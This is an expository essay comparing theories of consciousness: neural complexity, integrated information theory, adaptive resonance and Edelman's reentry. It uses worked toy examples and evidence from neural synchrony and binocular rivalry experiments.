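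But the full measure gives the copies and the parity system the same score, so the order at the top of this ranking comes from the approximation, C(X). The gap between the two systems' C(X) scores grows with system size. With 100 independent lamps and one that gives their parity, C(X) is 100 bits, compared with 1 bit for 101 copies. The full measure is 50 bits for both. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* suggests a natural link between neural complexity and synergy, information that exists in the whole but in none of its parts. Parity is the purest example of synergy, so the full measure must also depend on something else for the copies to score as high. They do so because they are more integrated.

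### Why a high score is not enough

Two tossed coins and a card that records whether they match form a parity system. Their C(X) is 2 bits, the highest that any three two-state units can reach, yet nobody thinks that they are conscious. The same problem arises with more coins, since a hundred coins and a card that records whether the number of heads is odd would have a C(X) of 100 bits.

Tononi and Edelman could fairly reply that they proposed high complexity only as a necessary condition, and that coins do not interact by reentry. But then a scientist who measured a high value in an animal or a machine could not conclude from it alone that the system was conscious, and would still need to know how the system produced it. The hypothesis also sets no value above which a cluster is complex enough.

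Another simple case shows that two disconnected systems can score as more complex than a connected one, which is why the first part of the hypothesis has to come before the second. Suppose four lamps form two matched pairs, and the pairs are independent of each other. C(X) is 2 bits for these four lamps, but only 1 bit for four lamps that copy a single signal. The full measure is also higher for the two pairs, at about 1.67 compared with 1.5.

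Tononi and Edelman avoid this problem by identifying the cluster first. They divide the integration within a set of units by the information the set shares with everything outside it. If a set has 6 bits of integration and shares 2 bits with its surroundings, the ratio is 3. A set counts as a cluster if it has a high ratio and contains no smaller set with a higher one. By this test, the two pairs of lamps are separate clusters, so they should not get a joint score.

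### Which networks have high complexity

The 1994 paper also compared simulated cortical networks with different wiring. Complexity was high when the networks had features of real cortex, including dense connections, strong local connections that formed neuronal groups, patchy connections between the groups and many two-way links.

In 2000, Sporns, Tononi and Edelman used a computer to search for complex networks. They started with random networks of 32 nodes and 256 one-way connections, about a quarter of the 992 possible. The computer rewired the networks slightly, kept the variants with the highest complexity and repeated this many times. The resulting networks had densely connected groups of nodes and fewer connections between the groups, many of them two-way. Selecting for entropy or integration instead produced different kinds of wiring.

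The complex networks were also small-world networks, in which a node's neighbours tend to be connected to each other, yet it takes only a few steps to get from any node to any other. The researchers then examined maps of the connections in the macaque visual cortex and the cat cortex. Both had distinct but connected groups of areas, like the networks the computer had found, and both produced high complexity when the researchers simulated activity in them.

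This result supports the measure, because the computer had no information about what a cortex looks like, but it is much weaker evidence about consciousness. Grouped wiring also saves space and energy by keeping most connections short, so evolution could have favoured it without favouring complexity. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* makes a different criticism, that a network consisting only of modules can integrate their information only by synchronising as a whole, which is inefficient and leaves little room for the modules to do different things. Groups would then be only part of the answer, and the paper also examines rich clubs, which are sets of highly connected hubs that are strongly linked to each other.

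The simulations also left out some kinds of dependence. They used linear networks driven by Gaussian noise, which allowed complexity to be calculated from the correlations between pairs of nodes. In the parity system, every such correlation is zero, so this method would give a complexity of zero instead of 2 bits. The studies show which wiring supports complex patterns of pairwise correlation, but neurons may well depend on each other in ways that pairwise correlations do not reveal.

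### What the measure misses

Neural complexity compares the units' states at the same instant, but signals in the brain take time to travel. Suppose one lamp switches on and off at random, and a second lamp always copies what the first did one step earlier. At any instant the two are statistically independent, so their complexity is zero, even though the first lamp completely controls the second. An experimenter can reduce this problem by averaging activity over longer periods, but this also blurs faster changes.

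The measure also does not show the direction of causation. Two areas may be correlated because one drives the other, because they drive each other, or because a third area drives both. Only mutual driving is reentry in Edelman's sense, so a high value cannot confirm that reentry is occurring.

Neural complexity is also hard to compute, because the number of subsets doubles with every added unit. A system with 32 units has more than four billion subsets, and one with 300 has more than there are atoms in the observable universe. C(X) does not require calculations over all the subsets, but it still requires an estimate of the entropy of the whole system, and a recording of a real brain captures only a tiny fraction of the states the brain could enter.

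Seth and colleagues developed a measure called causal density to deal with the first two problems. It is based on whether the past activity of one unit improves predictions of another, beyond what the second unit's own past provides. Causal density is high when this is true for many pairs of units and the influences differ from each other. The measure accounts for delays and direction, and needs fewer estimates than neural complexity. But one unit's activity can help predict another's without causing it, and the method becomes unreliable if the statistics of the recording change over time, as they often do in a brain.

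In *Theories and measures of consciousness* (2006), Seth, Edelman and two colleagues compared neural complexity and causal density with a measure Tononi had developed, and concluded that none of them fully captured the relevant complexity. Since then, experimenters have mostly recorded brain activity without perturbing it to find out what causes what. Sarasso and colleagues identified 182 studies of consciousness and complexity, of which 159 used this passive approach.

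### How integrated information theory grew from the dynamic core

Tononi's measure is Φ, the central quantity of integrated information theory (IIT). In the 2004 version, the experimenter first divides a system into two parts, A and B, then replaces A's outputs with random noise, so that A goes through all its possible states, and measures how much information B's responses carry about A. This is the effective information from A to B. Because the noise in A cannot come from B or from a common source, any dependence between them must be due to A's effect on B. The experimenter then repeats the procedure from B to A and adds the two results.

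Tononi then repeats this for every way of dividing the system and finds the weakest link, which is the division with the least effective information relative to the most that its parts could carry. Φ is the effective information across that division. For the two separate pairs of lamps, the weakest link lies between the pairs and Φ is zero. Neural complexity does not reflect this gap because it averages over all the subsets. Tononi calls a set of units a complex if its Φ is above zero and no larger set containing it has a higher Φ. The complex with the highest Φ takes the role of the dynamic core.

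Like the core, a complex can change its boundaries. Tononi simulated a network with visual, auditory and more general areas, which formed a single complex with a Φ of 61 bits. When he deactivated the auditory areas, they dropped out of the complex, but Φ fell only to 57 bits. According to this theory, a person absorbed in a picture might stop hearing the room without becoming much less conscious.

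Φ did not solve the practical problems. A system of 32 units can be divided in two in more than two billion ways, and the calculation also has to cover every smaller set of units. Researchers have proposed simpler versions, but Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six of them on simulated networks of eight nodes and found that no two agreed consistently. Some gave high values when the network was both integrated and differentiated, as neural complexity is meant to do, and others did not.

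More fundamentally, Φ depends on how a system would respond if its parts were perturbed, while neural complexity depends only on the system's actual activity. Suppose two lamps each copy the other's previous state, and both are off. They will stay off, so their entropy is zero and so is their neural complexity. But if someone switched either lamp on, the other would follow, so there is 1 bit of effective information in each direction and Φ is 2 bits.

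Tononi applied the same reasoning to brains and predicted that one whose neurons were all silent but ready to respond would be conscious, "perhaps that nothing was going on". He also predicted that a brain would be unconscious if its synapses were blocked while electrodes forced every neuron to repeat the firing pattern of a conscious brain. The dynamic core hypothesis differs from Tononi's predictions only on the silent brain, which has no reentrant activity and so no core. The second brain would have the same neural complexity as the original, but it would have no core either because its neurons would not be signalling to each other.

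Later versions of IIT complicated this contrast. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* redefined Φ to depend on a system's current state, including its activity. But *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out the 2014 version, still holds that a system can be conscious without its units being active.

The theories also differ about what is sufficient for consciousness. Tononi and Edelman proposed conditions that a conscious process in a brain must meet. In 2004 Tononi identified experience with the capacity to integrate information, so that any physical system has experience to the extent that it has this capacity. Under the 2014 version of IIT, even a photodiode with one added memory unit is minimally conscious. The memory unit switches on after the detector registers light and makes the detector more sensitive at the next step, so the two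 units form a loop.

A small system with a positive score therefore poses a different problem for each theory. Someone who accepts the dynamic core hypothesis can say that the improved photodiode lacks other things that consciousness requires, but then has to specify them. Someone who accepts IIT doesn't have to do this, because the theory implies that the photodiode has a small amount of experience, but many people will see that implication as a reason to reject the theory.

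## Whether resonance and reentry are the same process

Some researchers use the two words as synonyms. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, write of "adaptive resonance (reentry)" and treat the choice between the terms as a matter of preference. In their theory, something becomes conscious when the cortex and thalamus broadcast it widely, and two-way signalling helps to hold it together. They describe Darwin VII, one of Edelman's robots, as binding visual features by adaptive resonance, although nothing in their account of the robot corresponds to the vigilance level or reset in Grossberg's theory. Baars worked at Edelman's institute, so their view is not entirely independent of Edelman's.

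*A Plastic Temporal Brain Code for Conscious State Generation* makes a weaker connection. It draws on ART for its account of activity that reverberates in loops through the cortex and thalamus, and notes that some researchers call such loops re-entrant circuits. This shared term is weak evidence that resonance and reentry are the same process, because researchers can use the same word without comparing the mechanisms they apply it to.

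Neither Edelman's 1993 review nor Grossberg's 2020 commentary, a reply to a paper on 13 theories of consciousness, cites the other author's work, though a comparison would have been natural in both. They may have discussed each other's work elsewhere. In the 1993 review, Edelman came closest to commenting on ART when he rejected connectionist models, in which individual connections store information. This describes ART fairly well. Grossberg claimed in 2019 that ART explained much more data than other available theories, which would include Edelman's.

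### Whether an ART loop counts as reentry

One way to relate the theories is to say that resonance is a special kind of reentry. The argument is short:

1. Two local populations of excitatory neurons that stimulate each other at the same time are engaged in reentry.
2. During a resonance, feature cells and category cells stimulate each other in this way.
3. Resonance is therefore a kind of reentry.

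The second premise is true only once there is an input. Before the input arrives, the matching rule keeps the feature cells from firing, so signals travel down from the category but none come back up. *Why the Brain Knows More than We Do* calls these primed cells "subliminally active". The premise also requires a category to be a population of neurons. In fuzzy ART a category is a single unit, so that unit would have to stand for a group of cells, as the units in Darwin VIII did.

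The first premise is the definition that Edelman and Gally gave in 2013. Edelman's 1993 definition is harder for ART to meet, because he also stated that reentry has no necessary preferred direction and no predefined input or output function. In ART, signals going up can make category cells fire, while signals coming down normally only adjust the response of feature cells, so the two levels have different functions from the start. But "no necessary" direction still allows exchanges that have one, and in 2013 Edelman and Gally wrote that the long fibres within each hemisphere carry "top-down" and "bottom-up" signals.

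ART's origin is a more serious obstacle, because Grossberg derived the theory from a problem about correcting errors, and Edelman always insisted that reentry is not error-correcting feedback. Edelman and Gally describe such feedback as a signal that travels along its own preset path and whose size depends on the difference between desired and actual output. A top-down expectation does not fit this description. The dog category sends down the same pattern whether the animal in view is a dog or a fox, so the pattern cannot measure the error. The pattern is also learned from experience and travels along many connections in parallel.

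The reset signal fits Edelman's idea of feedback much better. The orienting system sends it when the features that survive the match fall below the vigilance threshold. Like a thermostat's signal, it has a preset standard, its own path and a fixed meaning. It is cruder than most engineers' error signals because it doesn't indicate which category should take over, but Edelman could reasonably have called it feedback.

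An ART circuit therefore contains a reentrant loop and an error-correcting controller, and only the loop resonates. By the 2013 definition, resonance is a kind of reentry. This is a modest result because the definition covers almost any mutual excitation between two populations, including that between the stripes and bumps groups in Edelman's classification couple. Those groups have no expectation to match, no vigilance level and no reset, so not all reentry is resonance. Two researchers could agree that a loop is reentrant but disagree about whether it supports consciousness.

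### What the two kinds of loop do

| | Adaptive resonance | Reentry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is exchanged | Features go up and a learned expectation comes down | Signals that correlate the activity of separate maps |
| Hierarchy | Feature level and category level | No necessary direction |
| What permits learning | A good enough match that lasts | Correlated activity, biased by value |
| Value and emotion | Guide attention and support feelings | Influence which synapses change |
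| Scale | Two levels are enough | For consciousness, a cluster across the cortex and thalamus |
| Course over time | Settles into a stable state | Moves constantly from one state to the next |
| Memory | A prototype held in the weights | Changes across populations of synapses |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. For example, Edelman also wrote about matching. Closer To Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry* quotes a 2003 paper in which he proposed that experience selects circuit variants that "match novel signals". In 1993 he described loops that continually match an animal's movements to what it senses. But in Edelman's theory a match is a matter of degree, and the best-fitting circuits strengthen the most. ART has a cut-off, the vigilance level, and an exchange ends if the match falls even slightly below it.

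Both theories also involve competition. Edelman and Gally cite evidence that reentrant networks can suppress rival patterns until one wins, and suggest that attention may arise partly from this competition. ART's categories compete too, but the orienting system can then remove a winner that fits the input badly. Edelman's theory has no such second step, and a winning pattern lasts until its own activity changes the neurons or synapses, or until a stronger pattern replaces it.

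The theories differ over value more clearly than the models do. In Edelman's theory, value systems spread their signals widely and alter how easily synapses change, whereas an ART network can learn a category without a value signal. But in Darwin VIII, one of Edelman's own models, the modifiable connections between visual areas changed according to the timing of activity alone, so some perceptual learning did not depend on value.

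A resonance can spread beyond the two areas where it starts. Grossberg predicts that the surface–shroud resonance starts between V4 and the posterior parietal cortex, then spreads down to V2 and V1 and up to the prefrontal cortex. One of Grossberg's "laws" of consciousness, as listed by Closer To Truth, is that several resonances can resonate together. An ordinary moment of seeing could therefore involve much the same areas in both theories, though they differ about whether it must involve them.

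Grossberg's idea that the brain settles into a resonance is largely compatible with Edelman's idea that its state keeps changing. Edelman described the dynamic core as passing through metastable states, each of which holds together briefly before another replaces it. A resonance also ends, when it is reset or runs down, and another can follow, so it could be one of Edelman's metastable states. Grossberg explains more fully what holds such a state together, while Edelman explains more fully why it matters that the brain could have been in a different one.

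The dispute about memory is partly about words. Anyone who knew the code could read the prototype 110000 directly from an ART category's weights. Edelman denied that synapses store information in this way, but in the example of the striped, bumpy ball, an observer could also read the strengthened link between stripes and bumps as a record of the two occurring together. The theories disagree more substantially about degeneracy, the ability of several different circuits to produce the same response. With degeneracy, the synapses that help someone recognise a cup on Monday may not be the ones that do so on Tuesday. A basic ART network would use the same category both times, unless learning had changed it in between. This contrast is an inference from the two theories, and neither Grossberg nor Edelman proposed it as a test. It would be weaker for an ART model in which several categories respond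 together to the same object.

### A red cup in place of a blue glass

Suppose someone looks in a cupboard for a blue glass and finds a red cup. We can represent this in ART with six digits, one for each feature: an open top, rounded sides, blueness, transparency, redness and a handle.

| Pattern | Code | Overlap with the red cup | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The red cup in view | 110011 | | |
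| Learned category for the blue glass | 111100 | 110000 | 2/4 |
| Learned category for cups | 110001 | 110001 | 3/4 |

While the person searches, the glass category is active and primes the cells for its four features, but none of them fires yet. When the cup comes into view, the cells for blue and transparent get no input from the eyes and don't fire. The cells for red and the handle get input from the eyes, but the expectation doesn't support them and suppresses their activity. Only the cells for the open top and rounded sides fire. With vigilance at 0.7, the orienting system receives 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 units of excitation and 2 of inhibition, so it fires and resets the glass category.

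The cup category then becomes active. It matches three features, which is enough to prevent the orienting system from resetting it, and a feature–category resonance lets the person recognise a cup. If they had not been searching, the cup category would have been selected at once, because the input contains all three of its features. ART therefore implies that looking for the wrong thing delays recognition. With vigilance at 0.4, the glass category would have passed the test, and the person might have taken the cup for a glass. Under fast learning, the glass category's prototype would then have lost the features blue and transparent.

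In this example, the person has learned from cups of many colours, so their prototype of a cup includes no colour. They see the red through the surface–shroud resonance. But this resonance and the one for recognising the cup both involve V4. If the learned expectation of a cup completely suppressed the cells for red there, the surface would have no red to fill in. So either the suppression must be partial or the two resonances must use different cells in V4. The algorithm does not show which, because it does not model surfaces.

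In Edelman's theory, groups in the colour map respond to red, groups in the form map to the rounded sides and handle, and other groups to the cup's position. Signals pass back and forth between these maps through connections strengthened by earlier encounters with cups, and the groups' activity becomes correlated without anything comparing the cup with a stored glass. Edelman thought that perception depends on action, so the person's eye and hand movements are also part of the process. Value-category memory connects the scene to the search, so the person is aware of a red cup that is not what they wanted. If they are thirsty and drink from it anyway, a value signal strengthens the synapses that were recently active.

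The search may still influence what happens. Suppose it adds 0.3 to the activity of the blue group, while the cup adds 1 to the red group. The red group is then much more active, and the person sees red. In very dim light, the cup might add only 0.2, leaving the blue group more active, so the person might briefly see the cup as blue. ART's matching rule prevents this unless something else reduces the inhibition, because an expectation alone cannot make the blue cells fire. Edelman did not set out an equivalent rule. He called reentry "constructive" because it can produce new responses in the maps, and he would have needed some limit on this to stop people from seeing whatever they were looking for.

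Two related theories help to show what is distinctive about ART and reentry. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, which *What if consciousness is not an emergent property of the brain?* summarises, holds that top-down signalling within the perceptual areas is enough for conscious perception. Like reentry, it has no matching test, and like ART, it does not require a brain-wide cluster. In predictive coding, higher areas send down predictions, and lower areas send up only the remaining errors. If someone expected a blue glass and saw a red cup, the expectation would account for the open top and rounded sides, so red and the handle would make up most of the signal sent up. ART also involves two-way signalling and a learned expectation, but it does the reverse, amplifying the features that match and suppressing the others. *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories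 with MaxCon* (Perez Velazquez, Mateos and colleagues, 2024) puts reentry and predictive processing in one family, but it deliberately concentrates on what theories share.

### Cases where the theories should disagree

Suppose practice has made the connections between two brain areas very strong, but the signals from one conflict with the expectation from the other. In ART, a reset should end the exchange before the person consciously recognises anything. Grossberg predicts this himself, and adds that a large enough mismatch produces slower rhythms in the cortex than a match does. Edelman wrote that reentry can resolve conflicts between maps, and he did not make agreement a condition of consciousness. If the loop belongs to the dynamic core, it seems the person could be conscious of the conflict while it lasts, but this is an inference from Edelman's theory.

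An experimenter could not keep the loop going simply by blocking the reset, because in ART that would be the same as lowering vigilance to zero. The features that did match would resonate with the wrong category, and the person would consciously misrecognise the object. Both theories would then agree that there was an experience. A better experiment would be to leave the reset intact and look for a burst of arousal that reaches all the categories just before recognition changes, which Edelman's theory gives no reason to expect.

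ART and the dynamic core hypothesis appear to make different predictions about a case in which V4 and the posterior parietal cortex still receive signals from the eyes and excite each other, but have lost their connections to all other areas. If a surface–shroud resonance forms, it appears to meet Grossberg's stated conditions for conscious seeing. Under the dynamic core hypothesis, the two areas would contribute nothing to the person's experience, because a neuronal group contributes only while it belongs to the large cluster that forms the core. Tononi and Edelman stated that condition, but applying it to this case is an inference, as is the whole ART prediction.

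Grossberg could respond that the resonance normally spreads to V1, V2 and the prefrontal cortex. But he describes this spread as happening after the resonance has begun, so he would need to add it as a requirement. The case is also hard to test, because the person could not report what the isolated areas were doing. Both theories therefore predict that the person would deny seeing anything. There might also be two separate experiences, of which the person could report only one.

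Edelman and Gally use the anaesthetic propofol as an example of a state that is integrated but uniform. Propofol produces strongly synchronised slow rhythms that depend on reentry between the thalamus and cortex, and they cite the argument that such widespread synchrony prevents brain areas from doing different things. On this view, reentry continues but consciousness does not. Perez Velazquez and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of four parts. If every part is connected to every other, only one configuration is possible, but if only two parts are connected at a time, there are six.

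ART does not generally require a large repertoire of states, though it rules out some uniform states in another way, because an on-centre off-surround circuit can cancel a pattern in which every cell receives the same input. The theories differ more clearly on a brain that could enter only one resonance, with the cells for red in a fixed pattern, and stayed there. By Grossberg's criteria, this brain could be conscious of red. The dynamic core hypothesis implies that it would not be, because it would be no better than the photodiode at ruling out alternatives. Grossberg and Edelman did not make these predictions themselves. Defenders of ART could object that a brain so limited would never have developed the categories that a resonance needs, but that objection concerns how the brain got into that state, not whether it is conscious once there.

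ART explicitly predicts that learning from mismatches is unconscious, because circuits cannot resonate while they learn this way. Grossberg holds that we learn to recognize things from matches, while circuits for space and movement often learn from mismatches. A person adapting to prisms, for example, would be learning from the gap between where the hand went and where it should have gone. Edelman does not divide learning this way. In his theory, correlated activity and value shape both perception and movement, and whether a person is conscious of the process depends on which neuronal groups have joined the core.

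The red cup example could be turned into an experiment on recognition. In ART, the reset protects the glass category, so its prototype should still be 111100 after the encounter. In Edelman's theory, groups activated by the search could fire together with the group for red, and if nothing prevented it, the links between them would strengthen. After many such encounters, people might become a little quicker to accept a red glass as the one they were looking for. This prediction is an inference, and a value system that responded only to successful searches could prevent the effect. An advantage of the experiment is that it wouldn't depend on anyone's report of what they experienced, but for the same reason it would test the two theories' explanations of learning rather than of consciousness.

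## Evidence from synchronised activity and binocular rivalry

Groups of neurons that excite each other tend to fire in synchrony. Experimenters can't observe resonance or reentry directly in a person's brain, but they can measure this synchrony and check whether it comes and goes with what the person sees.

In Edelman's theory, synchrony binds the features of a scene, and Edelman and Gally argue that two-way exchange naturally produces the oscillations involved. But synchrony can be too widespread, as in their example of the anaesthetic propofol. The theory therefore needs synchrony to be limited to the neuronal groups that respond to the scene, and to change when the scene does.

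Grossberg links synchrony with consciousness, learning, expectation, attention and resonance. In *A Neural Model of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hippocampal Theta Rhythms*, he describes synchrony as characteristic of cells that take part in gamma oscillations (faster than about 30 cycles per second). These include cells that group edges before attention is involved, so he too allows synchrony without consciousness. Synchrony in response to an unseen image would not refute either theory, but a clearly visible image that produced no synchrony anywhere would be a serious problem for both.

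### Synchrony in the visual cortex of cats

Both Grossberg and Edelman cite recordings from cats. In 1989 Charles Gray and Wolf Singer reported that neurons in a cat's visual cortex fired rhythmically, at around 40 Hz, when a bar of light crossed the part of the scene they responded to. The rhythm was strongest when the bar had the orientation and direction of movement that made the neurons fire most. Gray and Singer found no such rhythm in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, so they concluded that the cortex generates it.

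With two colleagues, they then recorded from neurons up to 7 millimetres apart that responded to different parts of the scene. The neurons fired in synchrony when one long bar crossed both parts. The synchrony was weaker for two separate bars moving the same way, and absent for two bars moving in opposite directions. Sporns and colleagues found something similar in their simulation with long and short bars.

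In 1991, Andreas Engel and colleagues tested whether connections within the cortex were responsible for the synchrony. They recorded from both hemispheres at once and found neurons that fired together with no average delay. This synchrony disappeared in cats whose corpus callosum (the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres) they had cut. If a rhythm in the stimulus or the thalamus had caused the synchrony, it should have survived the cut. *A Novel Interhemispheric Interaction* notes that other studies have also found these fibres synchronise the two hemispheres' responses to identical stimuli near the middle of the visual field.

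The cutting experiment is good causal evidence that fibres between distant neurons can synchronise them, as Edelman's theory requires. It is weaker evidence for ART, because it does not show that the signals carried a learned expectation. Grossberg and David Somers simulated this kind of synchrony in 1991, but they used cells that link edges rather than a category and its prototype.

The cats were also under anaesthesia and presumably saw nothing. The recordings show how synchrony arises and that it can depend on how the parts of a scene go together, but they cannot show whether synchrony is related to seeing.

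### How Edelman's group tagged the two images

Tononi, Ramesh Srinivasan, Patrick Russell and Edelman looked for that connection in 1998 using binocular rivalry, in which perception alternates while the images stay the same. Seven people wore coloured filters, so that a red vertical grating reached one eye and a blue horizontal one reached the other. They signalled which grating they saw while 148 sensors around the head recorded the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical currents, a method called magnetoencephalography (MEG).

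Each grating flickered at its own rate, a technique called frequency tagging. Suppose the red grating flickers 8 times per second (8 Hz) and the blue one 10 times. Neurons that respond to a grating produce a signal that repeats at that grating's rate. The recording contains both signals, but a Fourier analysis can separate them by frequency, so the power at 8 Hz measures the brain's response to the red grating.

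Many sensors, in a horseshoe running from the back of the head to the front, picked up both tags whether or not the person saw the corresponding grating. In many of these sensors, including some outside the visual areas, the power at a grating's frequency was 50 to 85 per cent lower when the person did not see the grating. The brain evidently responded to the unseen grating too, but much more strongly when the person saw it.

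The power at one sensor can rise either because nearby neurons fire closer together in time or because each of them responds more strongly. In *Increased Synchronization of Neuromagnetic Responses during Conscious Perception* (1999), Srinivasan, Russell and colleagues therefore also measured coherence between widely separated sensors. Coherence ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how consistent the timing difference between two signals is. To calculate it for signals of constant strength, the experimenter can divide the recording into segments, represent the timing difference in each as an arrow of length 1 on a clock face, average the arrows and square the length of the average arrow. If all the arrows point the same way, coherence is 1. If three of four point up and one points down, the average arrow has length 0.5, so coherence is 0.25.

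When people perceived a grating, coherence at its frequency increased markedly within and between the hemispheres. Edelman's theory predicts this if the seen grating recruits a large cluster of areas that exchange signals.

A simpler explanation, though, is that a single source in the visual cortex becomes stronger. Magnetic fields spread, so one source can reach many sensors. Suppose a source contributes power S to each of two sensors, and each sensor also picks up unrelated noise with a power of 1. The coherence between them is (S/(S + 1))². If S rises from 1 to 4 when the person sees the grating, coherence rises from 0.25 to 0.64, although the signal still comes from only one area. The drop in S from 4 back to 1 is a fall of 75 per cent, which is well within the range that Tononi and colleagues found. Comparing only distant sensors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

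Other researchers later repeated this kind of experiment and examined the phase of the tagged signals. They also found the tags across the whole head, but traced them to a limited set of sources in the occipital lobe. The earlier increases in coherence may therefore have come from pairs of sensors picking up the same sources.

Some later studies estimated where in the brain the signals came from. Bock, Fesi and colleagues (2019), in *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network*, tested ten people and found that responses in V1 and in areas along the underside of the temporal lobe followed perception. Cosmelli, David and colleagues (2004), in *Waves of consciousness*, reported that patterns of synchrony distributed across the brain followed the dominant image. We can conclude fairly safely that the tagged response grows when a person sees the image, but much less safely that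 distant areas synchronise at the tagged frequency.

### Attention and report

A tagged response also grows when a person pays attention to the flickering object. *Individual differences in attention influence perceptual decision making* describes how researchers use the size of this response to measure attention. During rivalry, people probably attend to whichever image they can see, so the effects that Edelman's group found could reflect attention instead of awareness. The relationship between attention and awareness may be more complicated, since Davidson, Alais and colleagues (2018) argue in *Attention periodically samples competing stimuli during binocular rivalry* that attention moves back and forth between the seen and unseen images.

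Attention and awareness differ more clearly in perceptual filling-in, an illusion in which an object away from the centre of view seems to vanish into the surrounding texture. Davidson, Mithen and colleagues, in *The SSVEP tracks attention, not consciousness, during perceptual filling-in*, tagged the objects that disappeared. The tagged response increased when people stopped seeing an object, the opposite of what happens in rivalry, and the increase accompanied a separate sign of attention in the brain's slower rhythms. A stronger tagged response therefore does not reliably show that a person sees the tagged object.

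Some of the effects, especially those at the front of the head, may also come from the act of reporting. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues inferred which image people saw from their eye movements and pupil size, so people did not have to report it on some trials. On those trials, activity in the frontal lobes during switches was much lower, while activity in visual areas changed less. Edelman's group asked for reports throughout, so some of the frontal activity they recorded could have come from noticing a change and preparing to signal it.

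The tags might help with this problem. Laukkonen, Lewis-Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking rivalry with neural rhythms*, combined tagged responses from many electrodes to identify what a person was seeing. An experimenter who could do this reliably would not need key presses. But experimenters would still have to check the method against reports at some point, and it could follow attention, as the tags did in filling-in.

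### What makes the two images alternate

In 2008, Grossberg and three colleagues, including Arash Yazdanbakhsh, published a model of rivalry in *How does binocular rivalry emerge from cortical mechanisms of 3-D vision?* In the model, the alternation begins among the bipole cells in V2, which complete the outlines of surfaces. Cells that favour vertical edges compete with cells that favour horizontal edges at the same position, and the winning cells gradually use up their chemical transmitter.

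A simplified version shows how this produces a switch. Suppose each group of cells has a drive equal to 2 times the fraction of its transmitter that remains, and an active group subtracts its own activity from the other's. At first the vertical group has 0.9 of its transmitter and an activity of 1.8. The horizontal group, still recovering from its last turn, has 0.4 of its transmitter and a drive of 0.8, so it stays silent. A few seconds later the fractions have reversed. The horizontal group's drive is now 1.8 and the vertical group can subtract only 0.8, so the horizontal group becomes active and silences the vertical one. The colour of the horizontal grating then fills in between the horizontal boundaries, and the person sees that grating.

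Switches in binocular rivalry come at irregular intervals. *Mountains and valleys* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2007), a review of experiments on rivalry and ambiguous figures, reports that the average time between switches ranges from about 1 to 6 seconds, depending on the pattern and the conditions. Short periods are common, very long ones are rare, and the length of one period does not predict the length of the next. A circuit that simply ran down and recovered would switch at regular intervals, so a realistic model also needs some source of irregularity.

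Grossberg and colleagues' simulations reproduced this distribution of durations, the effects of changing an image's contrast at the moment of a switch, and the patchwork of both images that people sometimes see. The simulations also reproduced the finding that people can go on seeing one image through many swaps when researchers swap the two images between the eyes several times a second. This finding shows that rivalry cannot always be a competition between the eyes. The model can account for it because its bipole cells combine signals from both eyes.

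Grossberg's rivalry model fits an impressive range of data with one circuit, but this does not test his theory of consciousness. The circuit alternates because of inhibition and synapses that weaken with use, and would do so whether or not anyone was conscious of the result. The surface–shroud resonance, which he now thinks makes the winning image visible, did not appear in his models until 2009. In 2020 he cited the rivalry model as part of an explanation that includes this resonance, but the earlier fit to the data did not depend on it. Edelman and Gally's explanation, that activity changes the neurons or synapses involved, is similar to Grossberg's but less specific. Rivalry therefore gives little reason to prefer either theory's account of why perception switches.

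Which image people see first is a better test of ART, because an expectation should strengthen features that match it. In *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning*, people learned which orientations tended to follow which, and rivalry then favoured the predicted orientation, as we would expect from ART. However, the same paper notes that an earlier study with natural images found the opposite effect. That result fits predictive coding better, since in that theory the brain suppresses expected features. ART would need to explain why the type of image makes a difference.

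In monkeys, according to the same paper, most neurons in the inferotemporal cortex follow the perceived image. Fewer do so in V4 and fewer still in V1 and V2, and no such neurons were detected in the thalamic relay. This is slightly awkward for Grossberg, who thinks that seeing begins with a resonance involving V4, though he could reply that only V4's surface cells should follow perception. Brain scans of people suggest that V1 follows perception more closely. In *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception* (2000), Polonsky, Blake and colleagues showed people gratings of different contrast and found that activity in V1 rose and fell strongly with the perceived contrast. However, scans measure changes in blood oxygen, which may reflect signals arriving in V1 from later areas as well as the firing of V1's own neurons.

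If so, feedback could be changing activity in V1 during rivalry without starting the switch. In *The spatiotemporal dynamics of binocular rivalry*, Dijkstra, van de Nieuwenhuijzen and van Gerven report evidence that signalling from later to earlier areas increases before a switch. Both theories include such signals, but the result does not show whether the signals carry a learned expectation.

### Fast rhythms for matches and slower ones for mismatches

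ART also makes a more specific prediction about rhythms. *Spikes, synchrony, and attentive learning by laminar thalamocortical circuits* (Grossberg and Versace, 2008) presents SMART, a version of ART with neurons that fire individual pulses and are arranged in the layers of the cortex. The simulated circuit produced gamma rhythms when an expectation matched the input well enough, and slower beta rhythms, of roughly 13 to 30 Hz, when the mismatch was large enough. These rhythms emerged from interactions between the cells and were not programmed in.

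In SMART, a mismatch affects the deep layers of the cortex first, and the reset then spreads to the other layers. In 2017 Grossberg cited three sets of recordings in support of this prediction.

Some of the evidence came from Timothy Buschman and Earl Miller, who recorded from monkeys searching for a target. Grossberg describes their finding as beta activity that accompanied shifts of attention in the frontal eye fields, an area that helps to control where the eyes look. This fits ART if a monkey shifts its attention because the object it has just inspected doesn't match the target. But Grossberg's 2025 review, *Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks for Perception, Learning, Cognition*, lists a paper that Buschman and Miller published in March 2007, and Grossberg and Versace did not submit theirs until that December, so the 2007 result can't count as a successful prediction. It may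 not fit ART very well either, because Buschman and Miller found that the slower rhythm between frontal and parietal areas was stronger when the monkeys used what they knew about the target. In ART, a learned expectation that matches its target should produce the faster rhythm. Buschman and Miller's 2009 paper on shifts of attention is better evidence because it came after the prediction.

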